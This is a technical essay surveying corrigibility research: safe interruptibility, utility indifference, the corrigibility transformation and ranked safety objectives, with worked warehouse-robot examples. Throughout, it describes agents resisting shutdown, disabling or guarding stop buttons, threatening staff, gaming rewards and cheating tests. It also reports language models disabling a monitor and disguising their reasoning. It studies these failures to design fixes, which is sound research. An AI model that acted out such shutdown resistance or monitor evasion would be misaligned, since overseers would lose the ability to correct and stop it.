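The proof concerns an imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral also served as the base policy, and a KL budget limited how far the agent could diverge from it over the whole conversation.

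With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated each empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. A language model judge preferred the unmodified Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent in 89 percent.

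A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base policy shows one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably exploiting Mixtral's uncertainty about people. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple whether or not it is the best way to earn reward.

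#### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps several plausible theories of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. Suppose three theories make these predictions about a power cut:

| Action | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the power company | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Send the staff home | 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
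| Disable the alarms | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.79, so the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 21 percent of the time. If one of the theories is true, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action, and the bound then applies to the risk from real people.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves that, with high probability, such an imitator converges to the person's behavior with a limited number of requests. But the exact method is intractable, and nobody knows how to approximate it reliably. A brain-like agent would also need several different models of people, and they could all share a mistake.

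An overconfident imitator causes a different failure. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept an imitator's average predictions fixed while gradually reducing its uncertainty. As the uncertainty approached zero, the KL penalty exploded and training became unstable. Programmers therefore can't fix the earlier problem by making the imitator more confident.

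### Which kind of closeness matters

An agent can also choose human-like actions and still reach situations that no person would. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the agent's reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step the agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose level drifted far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares the policies' *occupancy*, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there.

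They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (agent's frequency / base policy's frequency − 1), over what the agent does

If the agent reaches a situation a million times as often as the base policy does, that situation's contribution to KL depends on the logarithm of this ratio, about 14, while its contribution to χ² depends on the ratio itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the reward the programmers wrote has a correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. They prove that

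true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where each gain is relative to the base policy and counts in standard deviations. For a quantilizer making a single choice, χ² is at most 1/q − 1. If r is 0.8 and the scores follow a normal distribution, the guarantee is

| q | Measured gain | Deduction | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.80 | −0.06 |
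| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.97 | −4.1 |

These are worst cases. If the errors were random and normally distributed, a q of 0.01 would give a true gain of about 2.1. But an improvement is no longer guaranteed by the time q reaches 0.1, even though the reward function is fairly good.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulations where agents had learned to game their reward. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking highway on-ramps. In the tomato garden, a robot stood in a sprinkler, which made every plant look watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

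| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Comparing occupancy (the situations the agent reached) helped more consistently than changing the formula. In the pandemic simulation, KL applied to occupancy did best. The results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers reported the best penalty weight for each method, and programmers couldn't pick it that way without access to the true reward.

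A brain-like agent could use its world model to predict which situations a person would reach and compare them with the situations its own plan would lead to. This would catch a gradual drift away from human behavior that checking each action separately would miss. But the theorem requires the agent to avoid any situation the base policy never reaches, which rules out most inventions.

### Tasks that no human has done

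The quantilizer's bound applies to good results as well as bad ones. Suppose the company wants a new kind of battery for its robots, and a competent person's plan has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing one. With q at 0.01, the agent's chance is at most one in ten billion. The agent would need a q of about one in a trillion to succeed reliably, and the bound would then allow a disaster every time.

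People invent things, but they learn for years first. The programmers could use the world model to predict what a person would do after five years of battery research. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce this prediction. He imagines a language-model-style imitator that is shown a game-playing program improving over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights, but the trained imitator's weights stay fixed, so to continue the pattern it would have to reproduce a whole learning algorithm in its activations. Byrnes thinks the imitator could imitate a person as he is today, or after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not his development over years of building a new field.

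A commenter objected that a language model can write notes to itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it will quickly understand. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a model trained on text containing no linear algebra. He predicted that it couldn't build on a linear algebra textbook placed in its context, because it would process the same unfamiliar concepts with the same weights each time it produced a word, and that its own notes would be just as unfamiliar. The commenter agreed that current models would fail, but thought that larger ones might not. Nobody has run the experiment, and Byrnes says his argument doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence.

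A brain-like agent keeps changing its weights, so it can update its model of people as they learn, but predicting five years of research that nobody has done is a different task. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it. So the world model would have to run a second learner inside itself, with a person's curiosity, habits and scruples, and the programmers would have no real researcher to compare it with.

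The agent could do the five years of research itself, since its learning algorithm resembles a person's. Its plans would then come from its own knowledge and desires, so the safety record of human managers would be weak evidence about the safety of those plans. The programmers could instead have it sample only the next experiment that a human researcher might try, then let people study the result before it samples again. That keeps the base distribution close to real human behavior, but the work moves only as fast as the people involved, and each separately quantilized experiment adds to the risk.

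## Interrupting an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption

A quantilizer lowers the risk of disaster without removing it, so people still need to be able to stop the agent while it works. If the agent learns continually, each interruption becomes part of its experience and can change its later behavior.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. It can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. If the robot learns from these interrupted trips, it values outdoor work at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and stays indoors. The reward function correctly ranked outdoor work higher, but the shutdowns reversed the robot's preference. A robot that could disable its stop button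 would have a reason to do so, because outdoor work would then be worth 1 again.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, whatever the pattern of interruptions, it still learns to act as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. It learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. In the formal version, a stop temporarily replaces the agent's own policy π with an interruption policy, such as standing still:

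probability of action a = θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

The variable I is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the agent responds to a press. The definition allows θ to start low but requires it to approach 1. The interruption is part of the agent, so the robot's records show that it went outside and then stood still, as if it had chosen to.

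### What the update rules do with a forced stop

Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, both store a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. They correct it after each step, much as temporal-difference learning corrects a critic:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (value of the next action) − Q(s, a)]

They differ only in which next action they use. In this example, once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1, standing still is worth 0, and there is no discounting.

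| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Learned value of going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | 1 |
| Sarsa | The one the robot actually takes, even if forced | 0.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy, even if the robot does something else | 1, once it stops exploring |

Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of what the robot actually does, including the forced stops. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing only the next action in Sarsa's update.

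A brain-like agent's critic may need a similar fix, because the ordinary temporal-difference rule updates a state's value from the state that actually follows. Interruptions therefore affect its value estimates, just as they do in Sarsa.

### A button that sometimes has to fail

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, however long it runs. A perfectly reliable button can prevent this. If the supervisor halts the robot every time it approaches the edge of the loading dock, the robot never finds out what its other actions there are worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some presses. If n is the number of times the robot has been in a state, one schedule that works is

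exploration rate = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With both at 1, a robot on its 100th visit acts at random 10 percent of the time and ignores 10 percent of button presses. By the 10,000th visit, both figures are 1 percent. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such slow schedules are meant for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so the button could become reliable sooner in practice. But at the edge of a loading dock, the supervisor would rather have a button that always works than a robot that knows the value of driving off. The proofs also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

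Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealized agent that plans with a world model. The agent picks the first world that fits its experience from a list of all computable deterministic worlds, then follows the best policy for that world. It occasionally acts at random for a while, which can expose a wrong model. At step one million, it would start such a burst about once in 2,000 steps, continue for about 14 steps, and ignore about 7 percent of button presses. On average over time, its policy becomes as good as the best uninterrupted one. AIXI, a better-known ideal agent, isn't a good candidate because it may explore too little to find the best policy.

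Nobody could run either agent, but Orseau and Armstrong offer the result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The result depends on where they put the interruptions. The agent's model covers only the outside world, and its planner assumes that every action it chooses will go ahead.

### How other learners respond to overridden actions

An on-policy learner can still ignore interruptions, as Safe Sarsa does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares algorithms by the objective each one optimizes. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa find the best policy for a world without overrides. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future overrides but ignores any override of its current action. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and favor those that get the most reward, will get around overrides in any way that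 increases reward.

Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

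| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves | Cheats | 3 |

These results were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies learned to behave well only during the supervisor's check. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the lowest-scoring learners may be the most useful, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

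A learner that ignores overrides may also ignore damage that changes its actions. In small test grids, the learners that left their off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later moves erratic. Programmers can sometimes make a learner treat the two cases differently by choosing what to log as its action. Suppose a worn motor makes a robot swerve. If the log records the robot's command, Q-learning treats the swerve as a result of that command and learns to avoid wearing out the motor, but if the log records the actual movement, Q-learning ignores the wear. The programmers would therefore want to log commands for motor faults and actual movements for button presses. Logging commands for button presses would bring back the original problem. If people stop the robot every time it rains and the log records "carried a box, earned nothing", the robot will learn to stay indoors.

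A safeguard that works for each learner alone can fail when several learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he becomes afraid to use them even on snow. This could happen even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible by itself.

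### A planner that expects the button

A brain-like agent can avoid interruptions even if it hasn't learned to do so from reward. Suppose its critic correctly values a completed outdoor trip at 1, but its world model has learned from staff messages that the supervisor halts robots in the rain. If the forecast gives a 50 percent chance of rain, the planner scores the trip at 0.5 and the agent stays indoors, even if nobody has ever stopped it. A plan to go out while the supervisor is at lunch, or to block the stop button with a pallet first, scores close to 1.

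Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Interruptibility* that the technique changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it can't deal with an agent that foresees one. Model-free learners may or may not develop such foresight, but Byrnes stresses in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that model-based learners have it by design. The result for the idealized planner doesn't automatically apply to a brain-like agent, because the agent's world model includes itself and the button that stops it.

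#### Leaving interruptions out of the plan

Programmers could restore the missing separation by having the agent plan with a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a planner that can predict that someone will press the button but assumes it can keep acting afterward. The outdoor trip therefore scores 1 in any weather, and blocking the button gains nothing directly. Separate code halts the real agent when the button is pressed.

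If the world model takes the planner's proposed actions as an input and predicts their effects, the programmers don't have to find the concept of being halted in it. But the model could learn to predict the robots' movements from information about the computer that controls them, rather than from the proposed actions, which would bring the effect of the button back into the plans. In Byrnes's account of the brain, planning has no such input. "The robots get halted" is a thought like any other, and the agent could reach it in many ways, so the code would have to recognize all of them.

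The inaccuracy has a practical drawback. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people stop for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent ought to prepare for this, but if it plans as if it will never be stopped, it might start lifting a heavy pallet at 1:59.

The design also creates a safety risk, because in the imagined world the supervisor presses the button and the robots keep moving. A good model of people might predict that the supervisor will then go for the power cable, which gives the agent a reason to guard it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* cites simulations of a related design in which the imagined people attacked the agent because their input terminal didn't work. An agent might also plan to threaten the staff into helping it, and first block access to the button because people who can reach the button are less likely to give in.

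#### Discarding interrupted experience

Deleting every episode that contains an interruption can make an agent seek interruptions. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example that amounts to a choice between two actions. The first has an average reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 2/3 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average is 1/3. If people interrupt the agent whenever the second action is about to give nothing, and the programmers delete those episodes, the second action has a reward of 2/3 in every remaining episode. The agent switches to it, and people then have to interrupt half of its attempts.

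Discarding individual interrupted observations is safer. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this leaves the learned dynamics unchanged, even with several learners, as long as the agents can detect the interruptions. Detection is much harder when a worker stops a robot by standing in front of it than when someone presses a button.

The programmers of a brain-like agent would also have to decide whether to remove this data from the world model. If they keep it, the planner can foresee interruptions. If they remove it, the agent knows less about what people do around halted robots and could still learn about the button from messages.

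An agent may also need to know about a past interruption to resume work safely. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that rely on a learned memory of nearby traffic. When a supervisor temporarily took over, the drone's memory became less informative and collisions became more likely after it regained control. Their best design, which gave the drone information about the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74 percent. Such information need not give the agent a reason to resist, since it can know that someone has just stopped it without counting future stops in its plans. But the programmers would have to ensure that knowing about past stops doesn't lead it to plan around future ones.

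#### Changing the reward

Programmers could give an interrupted agent the reward it would have received without the interruption. Utility indifference develops this idea. Robotics researchers often do the opposite and teach robots to avoid interventions. *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, penalizes the steps just before a person takes over, and penalizes the last one most. This makes sense if people intervene because the robot is making a mistake. Safe interruptibility discards this evidence of a mistake, so if a supervisor halts a robot just before it hits someone, the reward function has to penalize near misses for the robot to learn to avoid them.

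Interventions are a noisy guide, however. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot, and their corrective actions were better than the robot's own in only 52 to 70 percent of cases. An agent may also have many bad ways to avoid an intervention. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a landing task in which an agent can avoid interventions by landing successfully or by never going near the ground.

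Penalizing shutdowns gives a planner that understands the button more reason to disable it. If each rainy-day shutdown subtracts 0.5 from the warehouse robot's reward, the value of outdoor work falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Disabling the button would still raise that value to 1, so the gain from disabling it grows from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Stopping is not obeying

A safely interruptible agent stops because code replaces its actions, whether or not it wants to stop. It also has no particular reason to keep the interrupt button working. If the button's wiring would make a useful spare part, nothing in the agent's learning rule would discourage it from taking the wiring. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep the code.

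Interruptibility now often has a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to put those controls outside the agent's reasoning, as in Carey's separate shutdown module. Telling the agent to accept shutdown is a poor substitute. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a language model weighs such an instruction alongside other considerations, and cites an experiment in which putting it in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made most models more likely to resist shutdown.

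## Making the agent indifferent to its shutdown button

Code that forces an agent to stop doesn't change the agent's goals, so an agent that expects its shutdown button to be pressed may still try to prevent it. *Utility indifference* removes that incentive by compensating the agent for any utility it would lose if the button were pressed.

Suppose a day of uninterrupted work is worth 100 to the warehouse agent, and a day on which the supervisor shuts it down is worth 10. The agent expects a press with probability 0.3, and disabling the button would reduce its utility by 2. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, and disabling it is worth 98, so the agent disables it. Now suppose the programmers add 90 to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the button. A day with a press is then also worth 100, so the agent expects 100 from leaving the button alone, however likely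 a press is, and does so because disabling it is still worth 98.

### The correction term

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that wanted to survive would take control of the detonator before defecting. An AI that valued its destruction as highly as a successful defection would have no reason to take that extra step, so the guard could still act. Armstrong's correction applies to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives. In every world where X happens, the AI's utility u becomes

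u − (average utility if X happens) + (average utility if X doesn't happen)

where both averages cover worlds with the same history up to X. The programmers need access to the utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, adapted this to a button that people press. Their agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. If nobody has, its utility is U_N, which covers normal work. After a press, it is U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down, a is the agent's first action, and

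f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

In the warehouse, f is 100 − 10 = 90. The agent can't change f after a press, so it maximizes U_S and shuts down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the method more generally as joining two utility functions with a switch, so programmers could also use it to replace one goal with another.

Soares and colleagues set five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build only helpers and successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They found that the correction does not meet all five.

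### When the correction is the wrong size

| Correction | Value of a press | Value of leaving the button alone | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 91 | Disables the button, for 98 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | Leaves it alone |
| 110 | 120 | 106 | Seeks a press, for up to 120 |

With a correction of 110, the agent would give up as much as 14 to make sure the button was pressed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might smash crates until the supervisor pressed it. If the agent loses 2 by causing a press, as it does by disabling the button, the correction has to be between about 83 and 93. The less the agent loses by manipulating people or equipment, the narrower this range becomes, so a more capable agent needs a more accurate correction.

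The right correction also changes over time. If a new contract raises the value of a day's work to 500, the correction has to rise to 490 immediately. In a brain-like agent, code could read the button's signal and issue the correction as a reward, but it would have to get both values from the critic. The critic might have little training data on shutdowns and could take weeks to learn the contract's value.

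Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, treat the desire for shutdown as a safety feature. Such an AI would press its own shutdown button if it had access to it. If it learned how to escape human control, it would shut down, which would alert the developers to a dangerous capability. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Their proposal is better suited to testing for dangerous capabilities than to running a warehouse, where the agent has to keep working.

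### No reason to maintain the button

Even an exact correction gives the agent no reason to maintain the button. Suppose the button's cable comes loose, and the agent expects a reward of 100 if it does nothing. Repairing the cable would reduce that to 99, whether or not anyone then presses the button, so the agent leaves the cable loose.

The same thing happens when the agent builds something that should respond to the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing a control program for new forklifts, and making them respond to the stop signal would lower its utility by 1. The programmers have set U_S to −1,000 for any shutdown in which the forklifts keep driving.

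| | Value with no press | Value of a press before correction | Correction | Value of a press after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts obey | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Forklifts ignore the signal | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The correction cancels the penalty for a failure at shutdown, so the agent has no incentive to prevent one. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will never accept even a small loss in its normal work to prevent such a failure, however large. They think this flaw will be hard to fix because the correction itself causes it.

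They also prove that before any press, the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. This can lead it to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The average without a press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 overall. A warehouse agent might arrange to do something alarming whenever a large order falls through, so that people press the button. Armstrong's quantum measurement avoids this because the agent can't make the result depend on events like the coin toss. But a stop button is useful only if people press it in response to events. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might keep the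 agent from managing the news.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent the ability to refuse shutdown. Each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any request that arrives through an approved channel, such as the stop button. The new reward for taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, or Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

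where Q is the long-run value the agent could expect under its original goal if it refused requests, and δ is a small bonus. In the warehouse, with δ at 1:

| Choice | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, refuse requests | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the button, accept requests | 73 | 101 |
| Disable the button, refuse requests | 98 | 98 |
| Disable the button, accept requests | 98 | 99 |

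The agent can refuse a shutdown request without penalty, so disabling the button would be wasted effort. If it accepts, it gets the same credit as if it had refused, plus a bonus that makes accepting the better choice. It also gets the bonus if no request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

The discount factor is 0, and the code issues the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so tampering comes too late to affect the reward. Hudson's post introducing the idea, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, contrasts this with utility indifference, which gives an agent a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs because the compensation depends on what it expects. The transformed agent can also have an accurate model of itself and the button, which safe interruptibility doesn't allow.

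The scheme doesn't need an estimate of what shutdown is worth, but it does need refusal to work. Suppose the agent thinks that when it refuses, the supervisor will cut the power anyway 10 percent of the time. Leaving the button alone and refusing is then worth 100 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 90 = 97.3, which is less than the 98 for disabling the button, so the transformed agent disables it. Hudson suggests having the critic also assume that the refusal succeeds. To learn accurate values, the agent must sometimes refuse successfully during training, much as Orseau and Armstrong's agent must sometimes ignore its button. Hudson conjectures that these successful refusals could become vanishingly rare.

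The transformation doesn't solve the loose-cable problem, because the agent earns 100 for repairing the cable and 101 for ignoring it. Hudson adds two more rules for helpers and successors. The agent can refuse requests on behalf of every agent it creates, so it no longer gains an advantage by creating disobedient forklifts. It also receives a large penalty for creating any agent that lacks the same property. The code therefore has to recognize when an action creates an agent, and Hudson doesn't have a general definition of what counts as creating one.

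In a grid where the agent randomly received a shutdown request 90 percent of the time, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in about 90 percent of runs. No other method reached 10 percent. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed that they intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, this fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent. Accepting shutdown did not stop the models from cheating, which they still did in 92 percent of cases. The experiment shows that these models can follow a goal described in a prompt, but it did not test whether training would instill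 that goal.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the *shutdown problem* as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley has proved that under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one. Most of the conditions are standard assumptions about rational choice. The most contested is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself.

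Thornley proposes removing the preference. The agent compares two possible futures only if it is shut down at the same time in both. When it plans, it considers how well each option would turn out for each possible shutdown time, and ignores how the option changes the probability of each time.

In the warehouse, leaving the button alone is worth 100 if the agent works all day and 10 if it stops early. Disabling the button is worth 98 if the agent works all day and 8 if a power cut stops it early. Leaving the button alone is worth more for both a full day and a short one, so the agent does that, even though disabling it would make a full day more likely. For the same reason, the agent won't give up 1 unit of value to repair the cable.

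Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained agents this way in small grids, where the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same episode length, so the agent learns to choose between lengths at random and to collect as many coins as it can within each. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both random choice and coin collection.

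Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this randomness can greatly reduce how much the agent collects. If a short life offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while the trained agent averages 50.5. The second measure doesn't capture this loss because it compares the agent only with the best result for each length. The objection is weaker when the agent extends its life by resisting its supervisor, since the training is meant to prevent that. But a warehouse agent that ignored how long it would last might also go without a backup battery.

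Hudson objects that the agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. If the supervisor presses the button and the shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the agent might spend its last seconds preparing for tomorrow's deliveries instead of parking the robots safely.

Thornley's rule is also difficult to apply to a brain-like agent, because the agent's critic gives every plan a single number and can therefore always compare plans in which the agent runs for different lengths of time. The programmers would have to put the rule in the planner, and the planner would need to work out from the unlabeled world model how long the agent would run under each plan.

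### Ranked safety objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) argues that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximizes can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment Nayebi considers. These environments have a shutdown action that gives zero reward forever, an action that permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, and disasters that earn a positive reward. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the highest genuine reward is 1, honest work is worth at most 10 and shutdown is worth 0, while tampering that sets every later reward to 2.1 is worth 21. Nayebi also constructs a case where the agent has to pass through a disaster to reach an even higher reward than honest work offers.

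This no-go result depends on the assumption that the agent values future rewards as it will receive them. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function wouldn't tamper. The setup also gives shutdown a value of zero, which leaves out any compensation for a press. Finally, the proof needs γ to be above 0, so it doesn't cover Hudson's transformation.

Nayebi's alternative has five separate objectives, with weights large enough that the lower ones can never outweigh deference to the supervisor. These weights meet the conditions if the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.5:

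| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 10 |
| Preserve the off switch | From −1 to 0, lower if the action changes whether the switch works | 8 |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Limit impact | From −1 to 0, based on attainable utility preservation | 5 |
| Do the task | From −100 to 100 | 0.01 |

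The warehouse agent would raise its task score from 73 to 98 by disabling the button and acting without approval. That adds only 0.25 to its total, while failing to wait subtracts 20. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step game always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Under that policy, the supervisor of a warehouse with thirty robots would be approving actions all day. The formula for the off switch also penalizes any change in whether the switch works, so it penalizes repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one.

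The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent has to learn its objectives. Even if the learned total were never wrong by more than 0.01 on a scale nearly 50 points wide, and the planner fell only 0.01 short of the best policy, the bound would allow violations in 16 percent of decisions. Over many steps, the proof also requires each safety margin to exceed anything later rewards could add. With the weights above, that holds only if γ is below 0.01, and no set of weights works if γ is above 1/9. Nayebi acknowledges that raising the top weight isn't enough once γ reaches 0.5, and suggests limiting the size of rewards.

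New agents would inherit all five objectives word for word. If an attacker modified an agent, no general test could determine whether it would ever violate the rules, because such a test would solve the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will ever stop, which is provably impossible. Checking the agent's behavior over a fixed number of steps is still feasible.

Soares and colleagues had warned against simply adding penalties for deception and tampering, because the agent would look for exotic ways to deceive or tamper that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Nayebi's weights make the penalties decisive, but the agent still gains by finding a harmful action that the first four scores don't penalize.

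### Getting the agent to want it

Each scheme assumes something about what the agent believes and what motivates it:

| Scheme | Beliefs | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Accurate values for both outcomes, though it plans as if nobody will press the button | The corrected utility, updated in every situation |
| Corrigibility transformation | It can refuse requests at no cost | The reward for its present choice and nothing later |
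| Equal-length preferences | What each plan would achieve for each length of life | Doing well within each length, with no preference between lengths |
| Ranked objectives | Whether its messages are true, whether the switch works and how much impact it has | The weighted total |

Byrnes objects that such schemes describe a motivation without saying how to instill it, and this objection applies to all four. The code would have to locate the representations of things like a shutdown switch in the world model, and the critic could still learn to assign high value to something else.

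Hudson's scheme handles the first part of the objection better than the others do. The programmers add an output for accepting or refusing requests, wire up the channels through which requests arrive, and give the critic an extra output that estimates Q. The code therefore doesn't have to find the concept of shutdown in the world model.

On the second part, a commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals* argued that trained agents don't end up pursuing reward. Hudson agreed that current models aren't really optimizing for anything, but replied that this also gives them less reason to resist correction. Training would still reinforce accepting requests with every action, and would never reinforce giving something up to avoid them. Hudson also argues that agents are short-sighted by default at the start of training and have to learn long-term goals.

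This defense is weaker for a brain-like agent. In Byrnes's cake example, an immediate reward was enough to create a lasting desire. Hudson's reward is high whenever the original goal's long-run prospects are good, so the agent could come to value those prospects for their own sake, and therefore value its own survival. The commenter also worried about the many training steps in which the agent refuses correction. Hudson suggested starting from a pretrained model that already understands the world, but a brain-like agent would have to learn from scratch. Hudson also assumes the agent follows causal decision theory, judging an action only by what it causes, and says there is no reliable way yet to train an agent to do this.

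### How general the problem is

Part of the case for these repairs rests on theorems about agents that resist shutdown, including one in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). In that theorem, an agent in a new situation can either shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states, including some recurring states that it can keep returning to. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, any reward function that favors shutdown can be turned into one that favors staying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the recurring states. With nine recurring states, at most about one in ten equally likely reward functions would favor shutdown.

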